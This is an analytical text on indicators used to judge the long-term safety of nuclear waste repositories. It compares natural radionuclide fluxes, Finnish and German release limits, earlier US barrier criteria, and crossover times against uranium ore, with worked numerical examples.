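The IAEA began its research project on natural concentrations and fluxes in 1999, partly because suitable data were scarce. According to Miller and colleagues, nine countries took part: Argentina, Brazil, China, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Finland, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They aimed to build a database of natural elements and radionuclides in rocks, soils and waters that analysts could compare with the intermediate results of a repository assessment. Becker and colleagues used data from the project while it was still under way. The IAEA's final report, published in 2005, also describes ways to use natural abundances to set criteria for repository releases.

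### How SPIN arrived at 60 Sv per year

Becker and colleagues based their flux reference value on the groundwater fluxes from two of the Swedish study's settings, both in a temperate climate. One was the inland pluton, scaled down from 490 to 200 square kilometres. The other was crystalline basement rock covered by sediments.

| | Inland pluton | Covered basement |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater reaching the surface (million m³ per year) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
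| Uranium in this water (micrograms per litre) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Uranium flux (kg per year) | 0.76 | 2.7 |
| Thorium flux (kg per year) | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Potassium flux (kg per year) | 4,500 | 16,000 |
| Radiotoxicity flux, uranium-238 chain (Sv per year) | 23 | 83 |
| Radiotoxicity flux, everything else (Sv per year) | 3 | 10 |
| Total (Sv per year) | 26 | 93 |

The conversion from mass to radiotoxicity works as it does for concentrations. In the pluton, 0.76 kilograms of natural uranium contain about 9.4 million Bq of uranium-238. Multiplying this activity by 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/Bq, the coefficient for the whole decay chain, gives 23 Sv. The uranium isotopes account for less than 1 Sv, and the rest comes from decay products, again assuming secular equilibrium.

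The two settings release nearly the same volume of water, so the difference between 26 and 93 must come from what the water contains. This difference in content results from a single assumption in the Swedish study. Miller and colleagues supposed that the water surfacing in the pluton had spent too little time underground to dissolve much, so they gave it a quarter of the dissolved load of deep groundwater. They gave the water in the covered basement the full load.

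Becker and colleagues averaged the two results and rounded to 60 Sv per year for a typical area of 200 square kilometres. But the two areas are not quite comparable. The pluton's 200 square kilometres include the ground where rain sinks in, while the covered basement's are only the lowland where groundwater comes out. The rain that feeds this groundwater falls on another 100 square kilometres of hills. Spreading the covered basement's flux over all 300 square kilometres lowers its value for 200 square kilometres from 93 to 62 Sv per year, and the average from 60 to 44.

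This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it shows how much the reference value depends on modelling. The flux indicator is attractive because it leaves out the uncertain flow of water near the surface, but analysts need that flow to calculate a natural flux for comparison. Becker and colleagues listed this as the indicator's one disadvantage. The uncertainty therefore moves from the calculated release to the natural flux. That is still an improvement in one respect, since hydrologists can investigate the present flow of groundwater at a site, which nobody can do for future diets.

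### How large an area to compare with

Natural releases of 60 Sv per year over 200 square kilometres average 0.3 Sv per year per square kilometre. The reference value rises in proportion to the area chosen, but the repository's release does not, so whoever chooses the area can make the same release look large or small.

| Area | Natural flux (Sv per year) | A release of 1.6 Sv per year as a share of it |
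|---|---|---|
| 5 km², the footprint of a hypothetical repository in the IAEA's 2003 report | 1.5 | 107% |
| 200 km², the area in SPIN | 60 | 2.7% |
| 500 km², a larger catchment | 150 | 1.1% |

Miller and colleagues give a physical reason for using the catchment, as the IAEA proposed. Its boundaries usually enclose the groundwater flow and erosion that would also govern a repository's release. This doesn't work everywhere, because some basins, such as those in central Canada, extend over much of a continent. For such places, they describe an alternative that counts only what enters or leaves a block of rock the size of the repository, typically 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres. At 0.3 Sv per square kilometre per year, the surface above such a block would have a natural flux of about 1.9 Sv per year.

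A catchment is a fair comparison if the release spreads through the catchment's water. But a fracture might carry most of it to one spot, whereas the natural flux emerges over the whole area. Suppose a repository released exactly 60 Sv per year and all of it entered the invented well, which supplies 10 million litres of water a year. Someone who drank 730 litres of this water would receive

60 Sv × 730 / 10⁷ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³ Sv,

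or 4.4 mSv a year. This repository would meet the SPIN reference value and exceed the strictest European dose constraint more than fortyfold. The area should therefore depend on where the release model predicts that the radionuclides will emerge. An operator who chooses a larger one should also show the result for the smaller one.

Wolf and colleagues at GRS used a much more local value for the Gorleben salt dome. They multiplied an aquifer flow of 48,000 cubic metres a year by their estimate of the groundwater's natural radiotoxicity, 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³. This gives a natural flux of about 0.33 Sv a year, which they reduced to a third, about 0.1 Sv a year, as their usual margin. Before the margin, the flux is about 180 times smaller than SPIN's, mostly because the volume of water is about 60 times smaller. The water's radiotoxicity is also about three times lower.

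The invented repository would release 0.11 Sv per year, which is about a five-hundredth of the SPIN value but roughly equal to the Gorleben value. The Gorleben value avoids the problem of the single well much better, because it counts only the natural radioactivity in one defined body of water. But it again requires choosing an aquifer, and it depends on a concentration that was hard to establish. If Wolf and colleagues had kept their first, implausible estimate of that concentration, the same 48,000 cubic metres would have carried 15 Sv a year.

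### Whether erosion should count

The SPIN value includes only radionuclides that groundwater carries to the surface, but erosion usually moves far more. Applying SPIN's conversion to the Swedish study's figures for both processes shows the difference over 200 square kilometres in a temperate climate. The last row uses worldwide totals divided by the Earth's land area.

| Setting | Groundwater (Sv per year) | Erosion (Sv per year) |
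|---|---|---|
| Inland granite pluton | 26 | 2,300 |
| Covered basement, whole catchment | 62 | 2,000 |
| Sedimentary basin | 120 | 2,200 |
| World average | 230 | 8,000 |

Counting erosion would raise the reference value for the pluton about ninetyfold. A repository that doubled the natural flux in groundwater would add about 1% to the combined flux from groundwater and erosion.

Miller and colleagues list four guidelines for choosing a natural process. The process should follow the same path as the repository's release, carry a large flux, deliver material in a form that the human body can take up, and continue over a long time. They expected no process to satisfy all four. Groundwater flow fits the guidelines on path and uptake well, since most assessments predict that radionuclides will leave a repository dissolved in groundwater. Erosion has the larger flux, but much of its uranium and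 thorium stays inside grains of rock. Ingestion coefficients suit dissolved uranium better than uranium in these grains, so the erosion column probably overstates the hazard by a wide margin.

Including erosion can still be justified, because eroded rock becomes the soil and sediment that people live on, and some of its radioactivity dissolves later. In the temperate pluton, the study attributes 65% of erosion to chemical weathering, which puts material into solution. A figure for groundwater alone therefore leaves out part of the natural supply of radioactivity to surface water. The IAEA considered both comparisons possible and left the choice to each safety case.

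The groundwater flux seems the better reference value for a release through groundwater, because it is more relevant and stricter. The erosion flux is useful as background if the operator presents it separately. It would become directly relevant if erosion threatened to uncover the waste, but in a temperate climate the pluton would lose only about 15 metres of rock in a million years.

The two candidate reference values, the natural fluxes from erosion and from groundwater discharge, can move in opposite directions as the climate changes. For a glacial climate, Miller and colleagues assumed that erosion removes 340 metres in a million years, about 23 times the temperate amount, and that no groundwater reaches the surface within the pluton. In a tropical climate, groundwater discharge is eleven times as high as in a temperate one, while erosion is a tenth as fast.

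This is awkward for an indicator that is supposed to be most useful for the distant future. Becker and colleagues compared their releases with a constant 60 Sv per year for up to ten million years, a period that would include many ice ages. The IAEA regarded a constant present-day value as acceptable because people know today's environment best. It also described an alternative, estimating how both the natural flux and the release would change. That would fit better with the Nordic argument that future changes affect natural and repository radionuclides alike, which holds only if both are estimated for the same climate. An operator that keeps the constant value is comparing a future release with the present environment. That can still give a sense of scale, but it doesn't show what share of the radioactivity at the surface would come from the repository at that time.

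### Adding up the flux over time

Becker and colleagues also tested the time-integrated flux, which adds up the radiotoxicity released in every year since closure:

time-integrated flux = ∫₀ᵗ (s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …) dτ (in Sv)

The reference value grows in the same way, from 60 Sv after one year to 6 million Sv after 100,000 years. Becker and colleagues doubted that such a total has any bearing on safety. Their doubt seems justified, because rivers continually carry natural radionuclides away and bury them in sediment, so nobody has ever lived with 100,000 years' worth of them at once. The total also combines exposures of people who live thousands of years apart, and the IAEA's experts had warned against something similar, adding risks that fall on different people.

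The growing reference value can also hide a dangerous release. Suppose a repository releases nothing for 100,000 years and then 600 Sv per year for 1,000 years, which is ten times the reference value for flux. By the end, the total release is 600,000 Sv, but the cumulative reference value has grown to about 6.1 million Sv, so the repository appears to have released only a tenth of the natural amount. The comparison lets the quiet period offset a release that falls on one group of people.

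Another defect is that the integral does not account for radioactive decay after release. SPIN therefore included a variant, the radiotoxicity outside the geosphere, which accounts for decay and the resulting decay products. The two gave almost the same curves for the first million years, because the radionuclides that dominated the totals, iodine-129 and caesium-135, have half-lives of millions of years. Becker and colleagues judged neither useful as a safety indicator, but they saw a use for the integral as a performance indicator for a single radionuclide. Dividing the integral by the amount of that radionuclide in the waste at closure gives the fraction that escapes a barrier before decaying inside it.

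## Limits on releases written into regulation

An operator who compares a release with nature has to choose an area, a natural process and a safety margin. When a regulator turns an indicator into a legal limit, it makes those choices once for every operator. The result also matters more, because an operator that exceeds a legal limit can lose its licence, whereas an unfavourable comparison with a river weakens an argument. A legal test must also specify details that an illustration can leave out, such as which possible futures to consider and how many years to average over.

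Finland, Germany and the United States have all written limits on releases into regulation, and each measures the release at a different boundary. The United States has since dropped its barrier criteria for the site they were mainly applied to, and Finland is about to abolish its release limits.

### Finland's two periods

Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) introduced its release limits in 2001, and specialists discussed them that June at a meeting in Vienna. The IAEA's proceedings of the meeting, *Issues relating to safety standards on the geological disposal of radioactive waste* (2002), describe such indicators as intended to supplement dose and risk "and in some circumstances replace" them. Two years later the IAEA supported using them only as a supplement, but the Finnish rule uses release limits in place of dose and risk in some circumstances.

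The current version is *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, which STUK revised in 2018. It divides the future into two periods. The first lasts as long as analysts can assess human exposure reliably enough, and at least several thousand years. In this period, the average dose to a self-sufficient family or small village near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well, must not exceed 0.1 mSv a year. For larger groups living around a big lake or on the coast, the limit is 1 to 10% of that.

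In the second period, the law limits the activity that reaches the surface environment each year, and STUK sets the limit for each radionuclide or group of radionuclides. The last column of the table converts some of these limits into radiotoxicity, using the usual dose coefficients.

| Radionuclides | Limit (GBq per year) | Radiotoxicity at the limit (Sv per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived alpha emitters: radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium, curium | 0.03 | 8.4 (radium-226) |
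| Selenium-79, niobium-94, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 | 11 (iodine-129) |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium | 0.3 | 0.17 (carbon-14), 0.6 (caesium-135) |
| Tin-126 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 | 11 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Palladium-107 | 100 | 3.7 |

A gigabecquerel (GBq) is a billion becquerels. Because a repository releases many radionuclides at once, it could stay just below every limit and still do several times the intended harm. STUK therefore requires the operator to divide each release s by its limit L and add up the ratios:

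s₁/L₁ + s₂/L₂ + s₃/L₃ + … < 1

Both the dose limit and the release limits apply only to the expected evolution of the repository. For rare events, such as rock movements that damage canisters or a borehole that hits one, operators must estimate the probability and, where practicable, the dose or release. STUK requires the probability of significant exposure to be very low but gives no figure. If an operator calculated that releases in one scenario would exceed the limits, it would have a reason to classify that scenario as a rare event, so the regulator has to check the classification as carefully as the calculations.

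The limits are binding, but Finnish law lets an operator propose another solution if it can convincingly show that the solution is equally safe.

### Applying the limits

Suppose a repository releases 0.02 GBq of iodine-129, 0.06 GBq of caesium-135 and 0.15 GBq of carbon-14 a year.

Iodine-129: 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2

Caesium-135: 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2

Carbon-14: 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5

The sum is 0.9, so the repository passes. If it also releases 0.006 GBq of radium-226, the sum rises by 0.006 / 0.03 = 0.2 to 1.1 and the repository fails, although radium accounts for only 2.5% of the activity released.

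The same release has a radiotoxicity of about 4.1 Sv per year, which is 7% of the 60 Sv per year that Becker and colleagues used as their natural reference value. A release that Finnish law forbids would therefore look minor on their graph. The release in this example is invented, but the German design in SPIN, whose flux peaked at 1.6 Sv per year, also exceeded the Finnish limits.

The two tests also disagree about which radionuclide matters. Carbon-14 supplies 2% of the radiotoxicity in the example but 45% of the Finnish sum.

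The averaging period can also decide whether a repository meets the limit. Suppose carbon-14 escapes at 2 GBq a year for 20 years and then stops. During those years the release is almost seven times the limit. The 2001 version of the rule allowed operators to average over as much as 1,000 years, which would reduce this burst to 0.04 GBq a year, 13% of the limit. The present guide allows a moving average over at most 100 years, which gives 0.4 GBq a year and exceeds the limit. The weakness of a long averaging period is that centuries without a release can offset a burst that falls on one generation. The 100-year maximum makes this harder and is much closer to a human lifetime. Becker and colleagues' time-integrated flux has the same weakness on a far larger scale.

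### How much the limits differ from a dose limit

The guide states two principles behind the limits. The radiation impact of disposal may at most equal that of natural radioactive materials in the earth's crust, and on a large scale it must remain insignificantly low. These principles concern impacts, but the limits are in becquerels, so STUK had to work out how a given release would affect people. It did so partly with model biospheres.

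The simplest version of such a derivation shows what follows. Let B be the yearly dose that one becquerel per year of a radionuclide would cause in a standard environment. If the dose limit is 0.1 mSv, the release limit for that radionuclide alone is

L = 0.1 mSv / B

Putting this into the sum of ratios gives

s₁/L₁ + s₂/L₂ + … = (s₁B₁ + s₂B₂ + …) / 0.1 mSv

The numerator on the right is the total dose in the standard environment. A sum below 1 would then be equivalent to a dose below 0.1 mSv, so the release limit would be a dose limit with the biosphere calculation done in advance.

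The actual limits differ somewhat from this because STUK also took natural radioactivity into account and rounded every figure to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. The limit for radium is close to the amount that groundwater would bring to the surface each year in one of the settings SPIN used, if the radium there is in equilibrium with uranium.

Still, the table shows the influence of the biosphere models. The radiotoxicity at the limit for iodine-129 is about 60 times that for carbon-14, but it would be about the same in every row if STUK had considered only the hazard of swallowing each radionuclide. The limits seem to account for the extra dose that carbon-14 causes through food.

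The Finnish assessment in SPIN, which assumes 100,000 cubic metres of water and 500 litres drunk a year, allows a rough check of these limits. Iodine-129 released at its limit would give a dose of 0.055 mSv a year, about half the dose limit for the first period. Carbon-14 released at its limit would give less than 0.001 mSv from drinking alone, so a limit this strict must be based on other routes of exposure.

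Becker and colleagues objected that limits derived in this way can add only so much to a dose calculation. The objection is fair, since the limits depend partly on guesses about the biosphere, but it does not make them redundant.

Release limits set in regulation apply the same biosphere assumptions to every operator, so no operator can improve its result by assuming a larger lake. They also correct the radiotoxicity flux where it is most misleading, which is for radionuclides, such as carbon-14, that reach people mainly through food.

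The release limits decide compliance in the second period, but STUK's guide still requires the operator to calculate doses using stylised models of the surface. These models must cover alternative ways the surface might develop and again assume a family or village with a small lake and a well where conditions permit.

A fixed list also has drawbacks. It has no entry for molybdenum-93, for example, which has a half-life of several thousand years and occurs in the metal parts of spent fuel. If specialists revise a dose coefficient, the limit stays the same until the regulator changes it. Like a dose limit, the list does not protect against an error in the release model.

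### Posiva's repository

Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear utilities, is the first operator to take a spent fuel repository through these rules. The repository is about 430 metres underground at Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast. Each fuel canister is made of iron and copper and surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet.

An intact canister releases nothing, so the result depends on how many canisters fail, when and how. According to the *Radionuclide Transport Report*, a joint study by SKB and Posiva of a variant with horizontal canisters, most canisters should contain their waste completely for a long time, but one or more failures within a million years cannot be ruled out. The report calculates the consequences for a range of cases.

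STUK (2015) reviewed the application to build the facility and concluded that exposure after closure would stay below the regulatory limits "with high probability". Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry first wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, STUK attributed the delays to deficient documents and to changes Posiva had made to the plant. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis.

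On 4 August 2026, STUK found that the facility met the safety requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. The dose limit and the release limits are both based on the Decree, so the finding implies that Posiva met both. But STUK proposed licence conditions, including an update of the long-term safety case and an earlier periodic safety assessment.

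The government granted the licence that October. It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters and is the first operating licence for a spent fuel repository anywhere, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva can't start disposal until STUK has inspected the facility, and it must submit the updated safety case within ten years.

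A finding of compliance does not show how far a repository's calculated releases fall below the limit. Repositories whose release ratios sum to 0.9 and 0.0009 both pass, but only the second would still pass if the model underestimated releases by a factor of a hundred. The margin therefore matters more for confidence in the repository than the fact that it passed. Turning an indicator into a legal test generally loses this information, but an operator can preserve it by publishing the ratios for each scenario.

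### Finland's return to dose

The release limits are unlikely to apply to Posiva's next safety case. The Finnish parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in 2026 (*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*). The government's bill gave 1 January 2027 as the intended starting date (*Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi*). STUK, the Finnish regulator, is rewriting its rules to match. According to its environmental assessment of the planned regulation on long-term safety, dose limits will replace the long-term release limits (*SMB-bedömningsbeskrivning*).

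STUK describes the reform as a move towards less detailed rules that set goals and do not depend on a particular technology. It regards very detailed rules as rigid, because their drafters can't foresee every situation. A table of limits for named radionuclides fits poorly with that approach. STUK also says it does not plan to make the requirements stricter or looser overall. If the release limits were largely dose limits in another form, as Becker and colleagues' objection suggests, replacing them may not change much.

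STUK's draft *Strålsäkerhetscentralens föreskrift om långtidssäkerheten vid slutförvaring av kärnavfall* brings the biosphere back into the legal test for the distant future by requiring the operator to estimate the dose to a representative person in a self-sufficient household. The operator must justify how long a period it assesses, and must choose models and data that overestimate both the release and the exposure. Comparisons with nature remain compulsory, but only as supporting evidence, along with simplified calculations, probabilistic analyses and "what-if" cases that test the barriers. The draft does not set the date when it takes effect.

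This brings Finland close to the IAEA's 2003 position, which uses dose as the criterion and other indicators to complement it. The draft is stricter than the IAEA's guidance in one respect, because the operator must include the comparison with nature.

### Germany's limit on the fraction that escapes

Germany, by contrast, has added a release limit to its dose limits. Its 2020 ordinance on safety requirements for the disposal of high-level waste applies the limit deeper in the system, at the edge of what it calls the essential barriers. In salt or clay, these are mainly the zone of rock that encloses the waste, while in crystalline rock they may be the containers and seals.

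For the expected evolution, the operator must show that no more than one ten-thousandth (10⁻⁴) of the radionuclides originally placed in the repository leaves these barriers over a million years, and no more than one billionth (10⁻⁹) in any one year. Both limits apply to the mass of the radionuclides and to the number of atoms.

A repository that leaked at the maximum annual rate would reach the total limit in 100,000 years. Over a million years, it would release a thousandth of the waste, ten times the total limit. The total limit is therefore stricter for a steady release, while the annual limit prevents a burst.

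For a hypothetical repository holding 10,000 tonnes of spent fuel, nearly all of it uranium, the fractions allow up to one tonne by mass to leave over a million years, and up to 10 grams in any one year. That much fuel contains roughly 2 tonnes of iodine-129. If the limits apply to all radionuclides together, as the wording suggests, half of the iodine could leave without breaking the limit on mass, as long as almost nothing else left.

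Counting atoms makes the test stricter for light radionuclides. An iodine-129 atom has little more than half the mass of a uranium atom, so the allowance of atoms corresponds to only about 540 kilograms of iodine, or 5.4 grams a year. The 540 kilograms is still about a quarter of all the iodine. The annual allowance has an activity of 0.035 GBq, a third of the Finnish limit, although the Finnish limit applies at the surface, after the rest of the rock has delayed the release.

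The fraction is a good measure of how well the barriers hold the bulk of the waste, but a poor measure of harm. Uranium determines the size of the allowance but mostly stays where it is, while iodine dissolves easily and moves with the water. The fraction is a performance indicator with a legal limit. It doesn't need to measure harm, because the ordinance limits dose separately, to 0.01 mSv a year for expected evolutions and 0.1 mSv a year for less likely ones.

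The German limit does not depend on anything outside the essential barriers, so an operator can't meet it by relying on a large aquifer or a favourable diet. The Finnish limits also prevent an operator from relying on its own choice of lake, but they let it count the effect of all the rock up to the surface.

### The American criteria of the 1980s

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further in 1983 and set a separate requirement for each main part of the repository:

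- The waste packages had to provide "substantially complete" containment for a period that the NRC would fix at between 300 and 1,000 years.
- After that, the engineered barriers could release each radionuclide at no more than one part in 100,000 per year of the amount left 1,000 years after closure.
- Before any waste arrived, groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the rock around the repository to the accessible environment, along the fastest path that radionuclides were likely to follow.

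Several barriers, each with its own standard, were meant to protect people even if the calculation for the whole system was wrong. Separate standards address the problem of the shared release model more directly than a second indicator at the surface does. The NRC could approve different values in a particular case.

The IAEA noted that the criteria had caused difficulties, partly because the key terms were hard to define. Engineers disagreed about how many packages could fail while containment remained substantially complete, and about how far the disturbed rock extended.

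Groundwater travel time was harder still, because water moves through the same site at different speeds. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress chose in 1987 as the only site to investigate, most water moves slowly through the pores of the rock, but some can run quickly through fractures. In the 1990s, researchers reported finding chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests deep in the mountain, a sign that some water had arrived within about 50 years. Later studies could not confirm this. Under a rule based on the fastest path, a tiny share of the water could disqualify a site even if it carried almost no radioactivity. A long travel time before construction is also a poor guide to how quickly a radionuclide would move from hot, disturbed rock.

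The release criterion also had a gap. The NRC exempted radionuclides that made up a very small part of the activity released. Iodine-129 could qualify because it has a low activity for its mass, even though it often dominates the calculated dose in the far future.

Separate minimum standards also don't account for barriers compensating for one another. A very durable container may make up for fast groundwater, and a slow path through the rock may make up for a weaker container. An operator who must meet every standard may spend money on a barrier that hardly affects anyone's exposure.

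A related problem arose with the limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 1985 on the total release over 10,000 years. As in Finland, the operator had to add up ratios. For every 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel, the limit was 100 curies (3,700 GBq) each for carbon-14 and iodine-129. That much fuel contains only about 35 curies of iodine-129, so all of it could escape without exceeding the limit. But it contains more than 1,000 curies of carbon-14, and the Yucca Mountain repository would have been in dry rock through which carbon dioxide can rise to the surface. Releasing a tenth of the carbon-14 could have broken the rule, even though, once diluted in the atmosphere, it would have given any individual only a minute dose.

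The EPA had derived its limits from the number of deaths that releases might cause across the whole population over 10,000 years, so tiny doses to billions of people counted. Whether they should count depends on ethics and on the effects of very small doses. Because the limits are in curies, someone who reads only the table can't see that this question lies behind them.

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a new standard for Yucca Mountain that limited the dose to individuals, based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee recommended a limit on individual risk in 1995. It advised against separate requirements for parts of the repository, because they could make the whole repository perform worse. In 2001 the EPA set a dose limit of 0.15 mSv a year for 10,000 years, and the NRC dropped its numerical barrier criteria for the site. The operator still had to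 identify the barriers and describe what each contributed.

The new rule kept limits on radioactivity in groundwater, the only indicator it retained from outside the calculation of dose from a person's whole way of life. It also kept the cut-off at 10,000 years, which the IAEA's expert group had warned against in 1994. A federal court struck down the cut-off in 2004 because the Academy's committee had advised assessing risk at the time it peaks. The EPA then added a dose limit of 1 mSv a year for the period up to a million years.

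Yucca Mountain never opened, so no repository has been licensed under the standard that replaced the release limits there. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for long-lived military waste in a salt formation in New Mexico, has operated under the older EPA limits since 1999. Salt lets almost no gas or water through, so the carbon-14 problem that undermined the limits in Nevada hardly arises there.

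## Containment times, ore comparisons and measures of single barriers

Concentrations, fluxes and the Finnish release limits describe what comes out of the rock. Other measures describe the waste while it is still underground, either by comparing it with natural material or by following radionuclides from one barrier to the next. These measures are less directly related to harm to people than concentrations and fluxes.

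### The waste and the rock above it

The IAEA suggested that operators introduce the comparison with nature in steps, starting with mass because most readers know what a kilogram is. Its example is a repository 800 metres deep in granite, covering 5 square kilometres. If the granite contains 10 milligrams of uranium per kilogram, the rock above the repository holds 110,000 tonnes of uranium. The planned Swedish repository would hold about 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel, so the uranium in the rock would weigh about 14 times as much as the fuel.

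Comparing activity gives the opposite impression, because the waste at closure has an activity of 5.7 × 10¹⁹ Bq, about 40,000 times the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ Bq of the uranium-238 in the rock. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the IAEA counted every radionuclide in the waste but only uranium-238 in the rock. Old rock also contains 13 radioactive decay products of uranium-238, each with the same activity as the uranium-238 itself, and including them reduces the ratio to about 3,000.

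At closure, spent fuel in the Spanish and German designs that Becker and colleagues recalculated had a radiotoxicity of about 120 million Sv per tonne, compared with about 31,000 Sv for a tonne of natural uranium with its decay products.

| Measure | Uranium in the rock | Spent fuel at closure | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 110,000 tonnes | 8,000 tonnes | Rock, 14 times |
| Activity, uranium-238 only in the rock | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ Bq | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ Bq | Fuel, 40,000 times |
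| Activity, with decay products in the rock | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ Bq | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ Bq | Fuel, 3,000 times |
| Radiotoxicity | 3.4 × 10⁹ Sv | 9.6 × 10¹¹ Sv | Fuel, 280 times |

The IAEA conceded that mass and activity have no direct bearing on safety and asked operators not to over-interpret them. An operator who showed only the mass would leave lay readers thinking that the waste adds little to what the rock already contains. The rock's figures also depend on the uranium content assumed for it, and using Miller and colleagues' average for granite would halve them in every row.

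### How long the waste takes to match its ore

The radiotoxicity of the rock stays almost constant while that of the waste falls. The crossover time is when the waste's radiotoxicity has fallen to that of a chosen natural material, usually the uranium mined to make the fuel and its decay products in the ore. Making a tonne of fuel takes roughly 8 tonnes of natural uranium, because enrichment discards most of it.

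With this reference, commonly quoted crossover times are between 100,000 and 300,000 years for spent fuel and around 10,000 years for vitrified waste. The time for vitrified waste is shorter because reprocessing removes most of the plutonium before the remaining waste goes into glass. La Radioactivité's *A risk indicator more pessimistic than radioactive activity*, a page for the public by French physicists, describes the lower radiotoxicity of vitrified waste as one of the arguments for reprocessing, provided the plutonium is reused elsewhere.

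The IAEA found that published crossover times differ by several orders of magnitude, even for similar waste. Much of the difference comes from the choice of reference. The table gives rough estimates for typical spent fuel from a light-water reactor, the most common type of reactor.

| Reference, per tonne of spent fuel | Radiotoxicity (Sv) | Approximate crossover time |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the rock of a 200 km² catchment, down to 800 metres (550 tonnes) | 17 million | 1,000 years |
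| Uranium in the rock directly above the repository (14 tonnes) | 420,000 | 100,000 years |
| Uranium mined for the fuel (8 tonnes) | 250,000 | 150,000 years |
| The same mass of uranium as in the fuel (1 tonne) | 31,000 | Millions of years |

Between about 10,000 and 100,000 years, plutonium-239 accounts for most of the radiotoxicity. Its half-life is 24,100 years, so halving the reference value delays the crossover by about that long. Later the curve flattens, so a small change in the reference value moves the crossover much further. The last row is an extreme case because spent fuel is still mostly uranium, whose decay products slowly build up again.

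The comparison also depends on how hazard is measured. CCNR's *How Toxic is Nuclear Waste*, from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, compares high-level waste with mill tailings, the residue left after a mill extracts uranium from ore. By its figures, the tailings are more hazardous than the waste after about 1,000 years. It measures hazard by the volume of water needed to dilute the material to the legal limit for drinking water, an index that the IAEA listed as obsolete. CCNR uses the comparison to draw attention to the danger of tailings, but an operator could use the same figures to show how quickly the waste becomes less hazardous.

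*Risks from nuclear waste*, a Swedish report, found that hazard indexes relative to an ore deposit had shifted as scientists revised their data on radiation and metabolism and their methods of calculation. In *Implicit Assumptions in Radiotoxicity Plots for High-Level Nuclear Waste*, Vogt and Frieß (2025) criticise plots that leave such assumptions unstated. Advocates often use these plots to argue for separating long-lived elements from the waste and converting them into shorter-lived ones in reactors. Vogt and Frieß note that "uranium ore" is not one substance and that analysts disagree about how much uranium the fuel requires. They also recalculated the radiotoxicity of spent fuel with dose coefficients for children.

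For a one-year-old, the standard dose coefficient for plutonium-239 is about 1.7 times the adult value, while the coefficient for uranium-238 with its decay products is more than 5 times the adult value. Using the child's coefficients therefore makes the ore more hazardous relative to the waste, and the crossover comes tens of thousands of years earlier. An earlier crossover doesn't necessarily mean safer waste, because a child who swallowed either material would be at greater risk than an adult.

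### Comparing a container's lifetime with the crossover time

The IAEA treats containment time as a complementary safety indicator only if the containers are expected to last at least about as long as the crossover time. The waste could then decay to a level that people may judge safe before anything escapes. If the containers last only long enough for the shorter-lived radionuclides to decay, their lifetime is a performance indicator for those radionuclides.

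A steel container that lasts 10,000 years might support a safety claim for vitrified waste, but not for spent fuel compared with its ore. A copper canister that lasts 120,000 years would outlast the crossover time if the reference were the rock above the repository, but not if it were the mined uranium. If the reference were the whole catchment, even a 1,000-year container would last long enough. An operator who quotes a single crossover time should therefore explain the choice of reference and show the result for a stricter one.

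A single containment time also does not show differences between containers. The Swedish repository will hold about 6,000 canisters, so if one in a thousand had a serious defect, six could fail early even if the typical canister lasted a million years. The Finnish assessment in SPIN covered this kind of case by calculating releases from one defective canister out of about 1,400. An operator needs to show how many canisters may fail in each period, because early failures may determine the dose.

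### What radiotoxicity in place leaves out

The radiotoxicity of the waste does not account for whether a radionuclide can dissolve, move through clay and reach anyone. For this reason, La Radioactivité warns readers not to confuse radiotoxicity with actual risk.

In the Finnish canister, for example, iodine-129 supplied about 300 Sv of the initial radiotoxicity of 308 million Sv, or one part in a million. The calculated release to the biosphere over a million years totalled about 450 Sv, two thirds of it from iodine-129. A curve of total radiotoxicity mostly reflects plutonium and americium, which hardly leave the repository, and gives almost no information about the radionuclide that dominates the release.

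The crossover time has the same gap. After 150,000 years, more than 99% of the iodine-129 is still present, because its half-life is 15.7 million years. A canister that lasts until the crossover holds the plutonium while most of it decays, but only delays the release of iodine.

The IAEA replies that a crossover time is a reference value for judging how long the containers last, "not a measure of safety", and that only a full assessment of the barriers can establish the actual risk. This describes its role fairly but doesn't solve the iodine problem. If the reference value doesn't account for mobility, neither does a claim based on it that a container lasts long enough. The IAEA also noted that crossover times are generally much shorter than the half-lives of the longest-lived radionuclides.

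Piet (2013) gives a better reason for using radiotoxicity. An engineer comparing ways of using and reprocessing nuclear fuel may have no site, rock or waste form on which to base a dose calculation. The radiotoxicity of the waste, if calculated correctly, is then a useful stand-in, much as the quantity of a toxic chemical is in other industries. Piet found errors in the literature, including missing decay products and misunderstandings about natural "ore". Ranking individual radionuclides by radiotoxicity can also mislead once the disposal method is well known.

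The radiotoxicity of the waste in place is also more relevant when something bypasses the barriers. A drill that brings up waste, or erosion that uncovers it, exposes people to plutonium whether or not the plutonium dissolves in groundwater. The IAEA thought comparing intact waste with ore might help when discussing uplift and erosion. For a slow release through groundwater, the operator needs to measure how well each barrier works.

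### Following radionuclides through the barriers

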